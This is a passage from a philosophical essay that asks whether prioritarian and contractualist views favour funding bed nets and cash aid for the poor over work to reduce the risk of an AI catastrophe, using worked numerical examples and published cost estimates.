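Age has a similar effect on the claims of the four people from earlier, who would all die in a catastrophe next year. The table gives the strength of each person's claim to safety under final-utility prioritarianism, with the poor adult's claim set at 1.

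| Person | Level if they live, and if they die next year | Gamma 0 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor child | 33, 3 | 4 | 10.9 | 47 |
| Rich child | 90, 6 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 24 |
| Poor adult | 38, 30.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rich adult | 89, 81 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both children have much stronger claims than either adult at every gamma shown. The rich child's claim is the strongest until gamma rises slightly above 1. So when a catastrophe would kill everyone, giving priority to the worse off mostly means giving priority to the young. A donor who wants it to mean priority to the poor would have to compare people of the same age, or rank people by how well off they are now.

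### Does being in danger earn extra weight?

These claims depend on how much a donor can cut someone's risk. People might also deserve more weight because their risk was high to begin with. Curran raises this possibility as a caveat to the argument that long-term projects change each person's prospects very little. If future people face a large risk, they can expect to be badly off, and even a small improvement in their prospects might deserve extra weight. Curran leaves the question open, but we can estimate the effect for people alive today.

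For expected-utility prioritarians, a baseline risk of 10 per cent lowers Ben's expected level from 80 to 76 and Amina's from 30 to 28.5. With logarithmic weights, each gets about 5 per cent more weight. A baseline risk of 50 per cent lowers their levels to 60 and 22.5 and gives each a third more weight. Even near-certain death would only double their weight, because it would halve their expected well-being.

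The increase is larger for children, who have more of their lives to lose. At a baseline risk of 50 per cent, the rich child's expected level falls from 90 to 48, which nearly doubles the child's weight. A higher gamma also makes the increase larger. At a gamma of 2, the same 50 per cent risk gives Amina and Ben each about 78 per cent more weight.

But when everyone shares the danger, the extra weight does little to favour safety over aid. The risk lowers Amina's expected well-being too, so small gains from aid get the same extra weight as her gains from safety. The weight on her aid relative to Ben's safety also stays the same, because the risk lowers their expected well-being by the same proportion.

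Curran's caveat matters more when only some people are in danger. Suppose that Ben alone has a 50 per cent risk of early death and a donor can cut it by 1 in 100,000. Amina's claim to aid is then about 14,300 times as strong as his claim to safety, compared with about 19,060 times if the donor removed a tiny risk entirely. The extra weight strengthens Ben's claim, but Amina's is still far stronger.

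Final-utility prioritarians would give Ben no extra weight. For them, cutting a person's risk of death from 50 to 49 per cent is worth as much as cutting it from 1 per cent to zero, because each cut has the same chance of preventing that person's death. Many people feel a special duty to rescue whoever is in the greatest danger, and only expected-utility prioritarians can treat this duty as a kind of priority to the worse off. To do so, they have to count a bad prospect as a way of being badly off, even for someone who survives.

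### A fate that everyone shares

A universal risk might also seem fairer than one that only some people bear. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that preferring equal risks can have an awkward consequence. The table illustrates it with four situations, each involving two people and an average of one death.

| Situation | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person is certain to die and the other is safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
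| Each has a 50% risk, and exactly one will die | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has a 50% risk, independent of the other's | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Each has a 50% risk, and they live or die together | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Suppose a planner who looks only at the number of deaths would rather expose two people to independent 50% risks of death than let one of them face certain death. Half the time, exactly one person dies under either option, so the planner's preference must come from the other half, when the independent risks kill either no one or both people, with equal probability. The planner therefore prefers an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death, and can't also be averse to catastrophes, in the sense of preferring a certain small loss of life to an unlikely large one.

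Keeney's result applies only if the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes and extend the analysis to linked risks. The link matters because two people can face equal risks with no chance that both will die, as in the second situation. A universal AI risk is like the last situation, where the risks are equal and the potential for catastrophe is as great as possible.

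If the two people are equally well off, utilitarians and both kinds of prioritarian are indifferent among the three situations with equal risks, but egalitarians need not be. Suppose each person would have 80 if they lived and 40 if they died. If exactly one of them will die, that person is certain to end up far worse off than the other, whereas if they live or die together, they end up equally well off.

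Fleurbaey defends a way of evaluating risks that captures this difference. Like his later method with Voorhoeve, it finds, for each outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. With logarithmic weights, the situation where exactly one person dies has a value of 56.6, the same as Edie and Fred's coin toss. The shared fate has a value of 60, which is each person's expected well-being. Final-utility prioritarians with the same weights value both at 56.6. A shared fate therefore removes part of what an egalitarian would object to, but none of what a final-utility prioritarian would object to.

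If everyone started at the same level, Fleurbaey's method would have the disturbing implication that a 1 in 1,000 chance of all eight billion people dying is better than the certain death of eight million chosen by lot. Many people would choose the opposite, and not only because they care about future generations. They might think it much worse for everyone to die than for a thousand separate groups of eight million to die at different times. Adler and colleagues show that a prioritarian can allow for this by applying a further curve to the total value of each outcome, so that extra deaths count for more when many others die too. Concern for badly off individuals doesn't imply this further curve, so adding it requires a separate moral judgement.

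The evidence about people's attitudes is mixed. An early test of Keeney's ideas, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, found that most respondents were averse to catastrophe and did not favour equal risks. A later review, Rheinberger and Treich's *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

In *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off*, Rowe (2019) offers a reason why sharing a fate might matter. He holds that people have a special complaint when someone else is better off at their expense, so that one could gain only if the other lost. He describes a hundred people who will either all keep their sight or all go blind. If they all go blind, nobody can complain of being blind so that someone else could see, and their solidarity remains intact. But Rowe adds that the chance that everyone fares badly together may be a further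 reason against such a gamble.

A catastrophe would still leave Amina worse off than Ben, at 15 to his 40. The gap between them would shrink from 50 to 25, but only because both had lost so much, and that seems unlikely to comfort Amina.

The conflict over the donor's money would also remain if Amina and Ben shared the same fate. If the donor pays for Amina's aid and the catastrophe then happens, she dies too, so Ben can't say she lived well at his expense. But before anyone knows what will happen, the aid is better for Amina and the AI work is better for Ben if the AI work cuts the risk by a small enough amount. Rowe holds that people's claims compete when their prospects conflict in this way.

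## Do claims-based views put aid to the poor before reducing AI risk?

Amina's claim to a gain she is sure to receive is thousands of times as strong as Ben's claim to a 1-in-100,000 cut in his risk of early death. Rethink Priorities and Curran each use comparisons of this kind to argue about how to spend money.

### From the transmitter room to mosquito nets

In *If contractualism, then AMF*, written for Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author argue in three steps. The first generalises from Jones in the transmitter room to the claim that a donor should prevent a few grave harms that would otherwise certainly happen rather than any number of tiny ones. Fischer and his co-author do allow some adding up of harms. They think that if a rescuer could save either Nora from death or other people from permanent paraplegia, enough cases of paraplegia would outweigh her death, but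 no number of paper cuts would.

The second step extends this to risks, assuming that contractualists should judge claims ex ante. Suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. Death would be equally bad for all of them, and a rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths on average, while helping Amy would prevent half a death. Rethink Priorities argues that the rescuer should probably help Amy anyway, because her claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's. If there were instead a thousand others, each with a 49 per cent chance of dying, their numbers could count.

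The third step applies this to charities. Bed nets lower some people's risk of dying from malaria. Work to prevent extinction lowers everyone's risk of an equally serious harm, but by a much smaller amount. The people who get nets are therefore in Amy's position.

Rethink Priorities concedes that AI could differ from an asteroid strike. If AI threatens people who are alive now, extinction is probable enough, and a donor can reduce that probability by enough, then AI work "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism". It adds that people commonly assume an effort might cut extinction risk by only 1 in 10,000, and that estimates of the AI risk vary enormously. Rethink Priorities doubted that most people would find the numbers high enough.

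### Ten patients or AI security research

Curran describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for a treatment that would almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. He could instead fund AI security research that would protect a country of 100 million people. Each resident has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe during their lifetime. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average.

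Ex ante, each patient would gain an almost certain rescue, and each of the 100 million would gain a one-in-two-million increase in their chance of survival. A patient's claim is therefore nearly two million times as strong. If Arthur compares claims one by one, he has to pay for the treatment. If he accepts partial aggregation, he must first decide whether such weak claims count at all against the patients'.

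Curran thinks that many people's tiny risks of death don't add up to a claim that outweighs the claims of a few people who are about to die. Nobody would experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects, just as no passenger on a late train experiences everybody's delay. It also seems disrespectful to cite such small risks as a reason not to save ten people who are about to die. And someone who could save a dying patient by accepting a one-in-two-million risk of death would have to accept it, as Harry had to cross the road, so none of the 100 million can object to saving a patient because of that risk.

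Ex post, it counts in the research's favour that it would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten patients. But either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, so Arthur can be almost certain that the research will save no one. Curran therefore discounts each possible death almost to nothing before comparing it with a patient's death, while Lazar and others would discount after the comparison.

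Arthur's choice is meant to model longtermist projects, and Curran argues against the idea that we should act on the claims of people in the very far future. The case doesn't depend on when the 100 million live, so they could be alive today. But the reason to expect such tiny differences from real projects is that nobody can reliably control the far future. Curran allows in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that people may be able to make reasonable estimates over a few decades or a century. For people alive now, the argument holds only if AI work changes their risk very little.

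Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives contractualists another reason to favour people who certainly exist. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver at a person, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. A death is equally likely either way. Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualism holds that we owe justification only to actual people, and the box may be empty. This reasoning could justify favouring living people over possible future ones, but not favouring people who get bed nets over people threatened by AI if everyone in both groups is already alive.

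Curran's conclusion also seems to rule out things governments obviously should do. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million inhabitants of a city. The government can either remove the danger or save Donald, a patient elsewhere who will otherwise die. Removing the danger would save 5,000 lives on average, but Donald's claim is 2,000 times as strong as any inhabitant's. Curran replies that a government can justify its disaster prevention as a whole. Across many volcanoes, floods and earthquakes, it will almost certainly save someone, and that person's claim is about as strong as Donald's. Curran admits that this reasoning could also justify a useless project if it belongs to a justified programme.

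The reply doesn't transfer easily to universal AI risk, because a catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once. If its probability is 10 per cent, a programme that removed the whole risk would still have a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody. Judging the programme as a whole does make a great difference ex ante, because the programme would raise everyone's chance of survival by ten percentage points, far more than a mosquito net could.

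### Rich Amy and the poor

Neither argument depends much on anyone being poor. Suppose Amy is as rich as Ben, with a lifetime well-being of 80 if she lives and 40 if she dies, and the 200 others are as poor as Amina, with 30 if they live and 15 if they die. Without priority to the worse off, Amy's claim is about 133 times as strong as any of theirs. It is 50 times as strong at a gamma of 1 and about 19 times as strong at a gamma of 2. Someone who accepts the reasoning about Amy should therefore help one rich person in great danger before many poor people in slight danger. Curran's suggestion that people who face a high risk might deserve extra weight would favor the poor only if they are the ones in danger.

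The argument seems to favour poor people because, in practice, they often face dangers that donors can remove cheaply. So it matters how much a bed net reduces someone's risk.

### How much safer does a net make someone?

Fischer and his co-author acknowledged that the cut in the risk of death might be fairly small. In 2023, an online commenter on Rethink Priorities's paper estimated its size from figures published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Where AMF works, malaria typically killed fewer than 0.3 per cent of people a year, and nets lasted about two years. Even a net that gave complete protection would therefore cut the average user's risk of death by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

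Nets don't give complete protection. If a net halves the risk where malaria is worst, it cuts that risk by 0.3 percentage points, or about 1 in 330. That probably overstates the average user's gain, although young children gain more than adults because malaria is more dangerous to them. A few people could gain far more. The same commenter imagined someone with a weak immune system who has a 30 per cent chance of catching malaria in a year and a 50 per cent chance of dying if they catch it. Full protection would cut that person's risk of death by 15 percentage points.

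These figures assume that we know who will get the nets. But Rethink Priorities likens an ordinary donation to giving nets to people chosen at random in some region. If a gift buys a thousand nets and any of a million people might get one, each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 0.3-percentage-point cut in their risk of death. That improves their chance of survival by three in a million, less than the 1 in 10,000 that people commonly assume for work against extinction. The third step therefore works only if the donor knows roughly whom the nets will protect, perhaps because the charity has chosen a district and will cover every household in it.

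### Mary's billion-dollar cure

Another commenter argued that contractualists shouldn't fund nets at all, using the example of Mary, who has a rare disease that will almost certainly kill her painfully. Curing her would cost a billion dollars, or about three dollars from each of 330 million Americans. Nobody's loss of three dollars is nearly as bad as Mary's death, so if we compare claims one by one, everyone has to pay.

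But three dollars is also close to the price of a net. Mary's claim is about 330 times as strong as a child's claim to a 0.3-point cut in risk, while Amy's claim is only 50 times as strong as that of each of the 200. Anyone who helps Amy for that reason should apparently also cure Mary instead of buying hundreds of millions of nets, which might save tens or even hundreds of thousands of lives. The commenter thought this absurd and concluded that contractualism is the wrong theory for dividing limited resources impartially.

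Fischer replied in the Rethink Priorities discussion that we can ask which option contractualism favours among those that philanthropists take seriously. They don't usually consider a billion-dollar cure for one person. This may be good practical advice, but a contractualist still has to explain why donors are right to exclude Mary. Fischer also suggested that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small amounts. That is plausible, but if claims weaken in proportion to their cost, donors are comparing something close to cost per life saved, and the number of people they can help matters after all.

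The commenter who worked out the figures for nets had a better reply. They suggested that any risk of death, however small, could count against any other, while the pleasure of a three-dollar ice cream never counts against a risk of death. Fischer said he would have given the same reply. This rule allows millions of small cuts in the risk of malaria to outweigh Mary's death. But anyone who uses it to favor nets over Mary's cure must also count a 1-in-10,000 cut in AI risk against a child's claim to a net.

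Mary's case is extreme, but the problem also arises among charities for the poor. Amina is certain to gain three units from aid. A bed net that cuts a child's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points gives the child only 0.09 units on average, if the child would gain 30 units by surviving. If expected gains determine the strength of claims, Amina's claim to income is over 30 times as strong as the child's claim to a net. Some contractualists may want to give a possible death more weight than its expected loss, but then they would have to do the same for deaths from AI.

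### Should small risks of death count?

Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that we should add up small risks of serious harm to different people. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die, while a hundred Texans will certainly die without help. A rescuer can either remove the danger to New York or save the Texans. Removing the danger would save 800 people on average, but if we ignore small risks, we have to save the Texans.

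Francis begins with a different case, in which a lottery is certain to pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk, so a rescuer who ignores risks that small has to save Ted and let 800 people die. Hardly anyone would accept this, so each New Yorker's small risk must count.

Each New Yorker faces the same risk in the first case as in the other. The only difference is that in the first case they will all live or die together. Francis holds that whether a person's claim counts can't depend on how many other people's claims accompany it. If so, the New Yorkers' claims count in the first case too, and if there are enough New Yorkers, the rescuer should remove the danger to them.

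Curran would have to reject this condition because, ex post, the same small risks can count for more when they are independent than when they are linked. The reason would be that the rescuer can be almost certain of saving no one in New York, and so can't tell the Texans that other people would have died in their place. That would understandably trouble the rescuer, but it isn't a fact about any individual New Yorker, and people who object to adding up claims usually insist on looking at individuals one at a time. Francis also doubts that saving New York would disrespect the Texans, even if it turned out to be wrong.

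Some defenders of the ex ante view accept the verdict about Ted's lottery but explain it differently. Johann Frick, for example, thinks that other moral reasons, such as the good done to whoever survives, can outweigh individual claims. Francis replies that those reasons would need their own rule to stop headaches from outweighing deaths, and that once we have such a rule we hardly need the ex ante view. In the Rethink Priorities discussion, Fischer called the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He would keep the view as one consideration among several, because it protects the people we know to be most vulnerable.

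Francis proposes a rule much like Lazar's. The size of the possible harm determines whether a claim counts, and the expected loss determines how much it counts for and which other claims it can exclude. This rule has its own awkward result when a rescuer can prevent either the death of one Californian chosen at random or a migraine for everyone in Texas. No Californian has more than a tiny risk of dying, so the rule allows the migraines to count, and if there are enough of them, the rescuer should prevent them instead of the death. The philosopher Joe Horton thinks any theory with this implication must be inadequate if its defenders also hold that no number of migraines could outweigh the death of a known person.

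Francis answers with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. If deaths from air pollution are proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that the industry should stop. It would seem much clearer that it should stop if making them instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. The example is good evidence that people distinguish known victims from unknown ones, but they may do so simply because unknown victims are easier to forget.

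Priority to the worse off could in principle reverse the result for the Texans. Francis notes that expected-utility prioritarians, who apply their weights to each person's expected well-being, might save the Texans, since people who are certain to die have worse prospects than people in slight danger. But they would have to give the worse off a great deal of priority. If each person's well-being is 80 when they live and 40 when they die, these prioritarians would save the hundred Texans only if gamma were above about 5. Final-utility prioritarians would remove the danger to New York whatever the value of gamma, because they count each of these deaths equally and the danger to New York carries 800 expected deaths, compared with 100 among the Texans.

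### How much could one AI project change?

Estimates of the risk differ widely. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. These aren't quite estimates of universal AI risk, because the question set no deadline and disempowered people might still be alive.

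Several researchers have given higher figures more recently. In September 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported the view of Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds that Hubinger meant within the next decade. It also lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50 per cent with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70 per cent within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Alarming opinions are more likely to make the news, so these three may not be typical.

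Other recent surveys asked different questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record, gave 70 per cent. Such an event could fall far short of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People with very different estimates of the risk could favour that.

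Suppose everyone faces a 10 per cent risk from AI, and all the safety work of the next decade could remove a fifth of it, or two percentage points. If a thousand projects contributed equally to that reduction, each would cut everyone's risk by 1 in 50,000. A project five times as good as the average would cut it by 1 in 10,000, so that figure seems closer to the top of the plausible range for a single project than to the middle. All these numbers are guesses, and some projects may achieve nothing or make things worse.

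| Person and help | Cut in risk of death | Compared with a child's net |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, or one of Arthur's ten patients | Nearly 100 points | About 330 times as large |
| Amy | 50 points | About 170 times |
| A child who gets a net | 0.3 points | Equal |
| Anyone, from an excellent AI project | 0.01 points | One-thirtieth |
| Anyone, from an average AI project | 0.002 points | 1/150 |
| One of Arthur's 100 million | 0.00005 points | 1/6,000 |

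Compared one by one, the child's claim to the net is stronger than anyone's claim to a single AI project. But it is only 30 times as strong as each person's claim to an excellent project, while Amy's claim was 50 times as strong as each of the others'. On a partially aggregative view that ignores claims less than one-fortieth as strong as the strongest, a rescuer would ignore the 200 people and help Amy, but a donor choosing between the net and the excellent AI project would have to count everyone's claims.

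The result also depends on how much money we consider at once. In the Rethink Priorities discussion, the commenter who estimated the benefit of nets pointed out that a larger gift mostly buys nets for more people, without making each person much safer. More AI work can keep making the same people safer. The commenter couldn't see how $100,000 would cut anyone's AI risk by a whole percentage point, but thought many people worried about AI would expect a cut that large from $100 million, or from $100 million a year for several years.

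To match the net, the AI work has to cut everyone's risk by 0.3 percentage points. That is 3 per cent of the risk if the risk is 10 per cent, and nearly a third of it if the risk is 1 per cent. Fischer agreed that these are the probabilities that matter, but he still favoured AMF because he was pessimistic about our ability to reduce AI risk and thought some attempts might increase it.

A small donor and a large foundation could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI programme. Each person has a strong claim to the whole programme, which the foundation can fund, but only a very weak claim to the fraction that the small donor can fund. It seems strange that what we owe someone should depend on how donors divide up the work.

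### When is priority to the worse off decisive?

Suppose the child who gets the net is the poor child from earlier, whose lifetime well-being will be 33, or 3 if the child dies next year. The rich child's will be 90, or 6 if that child dies next year. The table shows how large a cut in AI risk would make each child's claim to safety equal to the poor child's claim to the net, assuming the catastrophe would also happen next year.

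| Gamma | Rich child's claim to safety ties at | Poor child's claim to safety ties at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

If the AI work cuts the risk by less than 0.11 points, the poor child's claim to the net is the strongest at every gamma in the table. If it cuts the risk by more than 0.3 points, the poor child would be better off with the AI work than with the net, so priority can't favour the net. Priority can therefore change which claim is strongest only between those figures. At 0.2 points, for example, the rich child's claim to the AI work is the strongest without priority, but the poor child's claim to the net is the strongest at a gamma of 1.

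Few single projects could cut the risk by that much. For a cut of 1 in 10,000, priority matters only if it affects which claims count under partial aggregation. Without priority, the poor child's claim to the net is about 11 times as strong as the rich child's claim to safety. With priority, it is about 27 times as strong at a gamma of 1 and 58 times at a gamma of 2. If a claim must be at least one-twentieth as strong as the competing claim to count, the rich child's claim would count without priority but not at a gamma of 1.

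But a poor child who doesn't get a net also has a claim to safety, and whatever the value of gamma, that claim is one-thirtieth as strong as the other poor child's claim to the net. With a cut-off at one-fortieth and a gamma of 2, the rich child's claim would be excluded but this one would still count. A donor who gives that much priority to the worse off would then have to weigh the poor children who get nets against all the poor children who don't.

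## Does the answer change when weighted benefits are added up across people?

Comparing claims one at a time leaves out how many people have them. Standard prioritarians add up everyone's weighted benefits, so a great many tiny gains can outweigh a few large ones.

Suppose that for the same money a donor can either raise 1,000 people like Amina from 30 units to 33 or cut everyone's risk of early death by 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a tenth of the eight billion people alive are like Amina and would each lose 15 units by dying early, while the rest are like Ben and would each lose 40.

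Without priority to the worse off, the aid is worth 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 units. The average person would lose 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 40 = 37.5 units by dying early, so the AI work is worth 8 billion × 37.5/100,000 = 3 million units, or 1,000 times as much as the aid. With logarithmic weights, the aid is worth 1,000 × ln(33/30), or about 95. The AI work is worth 8 billion × ln 2/100,000, or about 55,450, which is still about 580 times as much.

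With the same weights, Amina's claim to aid was about 13,750 times as strong as Ben's claim to safety. Adding up the weighted benefits favors the AI work instead, because it helps eight million times as many people as the aid. Priority has a small effect by comparison, since going from no priority to a gamma of 2 lowers the AI work's advantage from 1,000 to about 385.

A higher gamma would not reverse the result either. Even if we ignored everyone like Ben, the 800 million people like Amina would together gain 120,000 units of expected well-being from the AI work, 40 times what the 1,000 aid recipients would gain from aid. Someone who cares only about the poor and adds up their benefits should still choose the AI work in this example.

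### What the same money buys

The example's weak point is the phrase "for the same money". In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent or more over the coming century. They think $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes, which would cut the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for figures like these, but they intend them to be very cautious.

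If that cut costs $1 billion, the aid in the example would have to cost $1 million per person. If the aid instead costs $1,000 per person, $1 billion helps a million people like Amina, and without priority the two options tie at three million units each. With logarithmic weights, the aid does about 1.7 times as much good as the cut. Priority now determines which option is better, but only because the costs happen to produce a tie without it.

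Three units for $1,000 is probably too high, at least for cash. GiveWell measures programmes against a benchmark equivalent to spending roughly $330 to double a very poor person's consumption for a year. At that rate, $1,000 buys three years of doubled consumption. If each doubling adds two-thirds of a point of life satisfaction, as the comparison between countries suggested, the gain is about 0.3 units of lifetime well-being. GiveWell now thinks that cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly do three to four times as much good as the benchmark, which would raise the gain to about one unit. On these figures, the benefit of the AI work is about three times that of cash without priority weights and 1.7 times with logarithmic weights.

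Saving children's lives is a much better use of the money. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that its grants to AMF for nets in 2022–2024 saved a life for every $5,500 on average. The averages for its other three top charities were between $3,500 and $4,500. As a rough check, GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* expects the programmes it funded that year, with $427 million, to save about 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000, although some of the money went to programmes with other aims. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough", and costs vary a lot from place to place. Its range for vitamin A supplements is $1,000 to $8,500 per life.

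At $5,500 per life, $1 billion spent on nets would save about 182,000 lives. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that the same amount could lower the risk of AI killing everyone by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. On these figures, nets would save more than twice as many people now alive, even without giving priority to the worse off.

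### Published costs of lowering the risk

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a larger package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, though they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. A cut of 0.1 points would therefore save at least five million lives on average, for $80,000 each, and a cut of 0.5 points would save 25 million, for $16,000 each.

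These costs are far above GiveWell's, yet Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States should pay for the whole package, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans alive today. They apply the cost-benefit test used by American agencies, which value an American life at $7 million or more. A programme can easily pass that test and still save far fewer lives per dollar than nets.

The package's average cost per life saved may also make AI work look more expensive than it is. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most about $10 billion for AI. If that $10 billion produced a fifth of the 0.5-point reduction, it would save five million lives for $2,000 each, which is less than nets cost per life saved. The fifth is a guess, because they don't say how much of the reduction would come from AI work.

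Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts years instead of lives. The average person was 38 and could expect to live to 70.5, so if a catastrophe killed everyone, each person would lose an average of 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in all. Assuming a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, Lewis estimated an average cost of about $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. If a net saves a child who then lives another 60 years, each year costs about $90. If the extinction risk were 10 per cent and the same spending removed the same share of it, a year would cost about $920, still about ten times as much as with nets.

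### Which assumptions matter

Most of the disagreement comes from two numbers, the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove. The table shows the cost per life saved, assuming the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive.

| Risk before anyone acts | $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $125,000 | $12,500 |
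| 1% | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 10% | $1,250 | $125 |

The highest figure is 1,000 times the lowest. Experts' estimates of the risk tend to be well above 0.1 per cent, so the top row probably understates the value of AI work. The right-hand column may overstate it, because nobody has shown that $1 billion can remove a hundredth of the risk.

The timing of the risk also matters. Greaves and MacAskill's figure covers a whole century, during which most people alive today will die of other causes. If everyone had 32.5 years left, they would lose only about a sixth as many years to a risk spread evenly over the century as to the same risk tomorrow. If an AI catastrophe came in the next few years, the loss would be close to the loss from one tomorrow. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who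 were alive in 2025.

Additional money also achieves less once donors have funded the best opportunities. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation focused on the risks of advanced AI was spending less than $30 million a year on them. Far more people work on the problem now, so the next $1 billion may achieve less. The same is true of nets. AMF received $55 million of the money GiveWell directed in 2025, and if it suddenly had $1 billion, it would probably have to work in places where malaria is rarer or people are harder to reach.

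### When a weight of 2 to 10 changes the answer

If saving a poor child with a bed net counts n times as much as saving an average person from an AI catastrophe, the AI work is better only if it saves lives for less than $5,500 divided by n each.

| Weight on a life saved by a net | AI work is better if a life costs less than | Cut in risk that $1 billion must buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,500 | 1 in 44,000 |
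| 2 | $2,750 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 5 | $1,100 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 10 | $550 | 1 in 4,400 |

A weight of 2 changes the answer only if AI work costs between $2,750 and $5,500 per life saved, and a weight of 10 only if it costs between $550 and $5,500. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $12,500 is above both ranges, so nets are better with or without priority. At $125, AI work is better even with a weight of 10. At $1,250, which the earlier table gives for two different sets of assumptions, any weight above 4.4 favours nets. Priority can therefore matter at realistic costs, but debating it is useful only if the cost per life is known to within a factor of ten.

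These weights apply to whole lives saved, so they differ from the weights on small gains. Suppose a tenth of the people an AI catastrophe threatens are young children with the same prospects as the poor and rich children described earlier, and the rest are adults like Amina and Ben. In each group, one person in ten is poor. Without priority, saving the poor child with a net counts for about 0.7 times as much as saving the average person, because the child would gain 30 units and the average person about 42. Priority raises this weight to 1.4 at a gamma of 0.5, 2.7 at a gamma of 1 and 10 at a gamma of 2. Weights of 2 to 10 therefore correspond to gammas from about 0.8 to 2, which is most of the range that seemed defensible.

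Priority has a larger effect here than in the comparison with cash because the net saves someone who would otherwise have one of the worst lives of all. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have already lived for decades, and most aren't extremely poor.

### Does the case for the far future survive priority?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the best way to help the far future does far more good than the best way to help people now, and that this remains true if we replace utilitarianism with final-utility prioritarianism (which they call "ex post"). They defend the second claim only briefly, observing that someone averse to risk has an extra reason to prevent catastrophes and adding that similar remarks apply to prioritarians.

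The analogy holds for AI work considered alone, since a catastrophe leaves its victims badly off. But the children whom nets save are usually even worse off. Compared with giving no priority, a gamma of 1 multiplies the value of nets relative to AI work by nearly four for people alive today, and a gamma of 2 multiplies it by about 14. Priority therefore doesn't strengthen the case for AI work over nets, though aversion to risk might.

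If future people count, Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion still holds, because their numbers are so large. Even on their most restricted estimate of the future population, $100 spent on AI risk does as much good as saving 100 lives, while they estimate that $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives. The AI work is therefore 4,000 times as good, or 400 times as good if the benefits of nets get ten times the weight. At that weight, the AI work would match nets if the future contained only about 250 billion people. That is 2,500 years of people at the ten billion lives a century they assume for a future on Earth.

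This requires prioritarians to count the lives that extinction would prevent, and the usual formula doesn't tell them how. They can't treat someone who is never born as a person at level 0, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover might leave a very large future population, perhaps of conscious machines, whose lives could go well or badly. Prioritarians would then favour preventing the bad lives, without having to decide whether it is good to create people. But this argument concerns a different catastrophe from one that kills everyone now alive, and it doesn't help someone who counts only present people.

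### Heikkinen's objection to adding up

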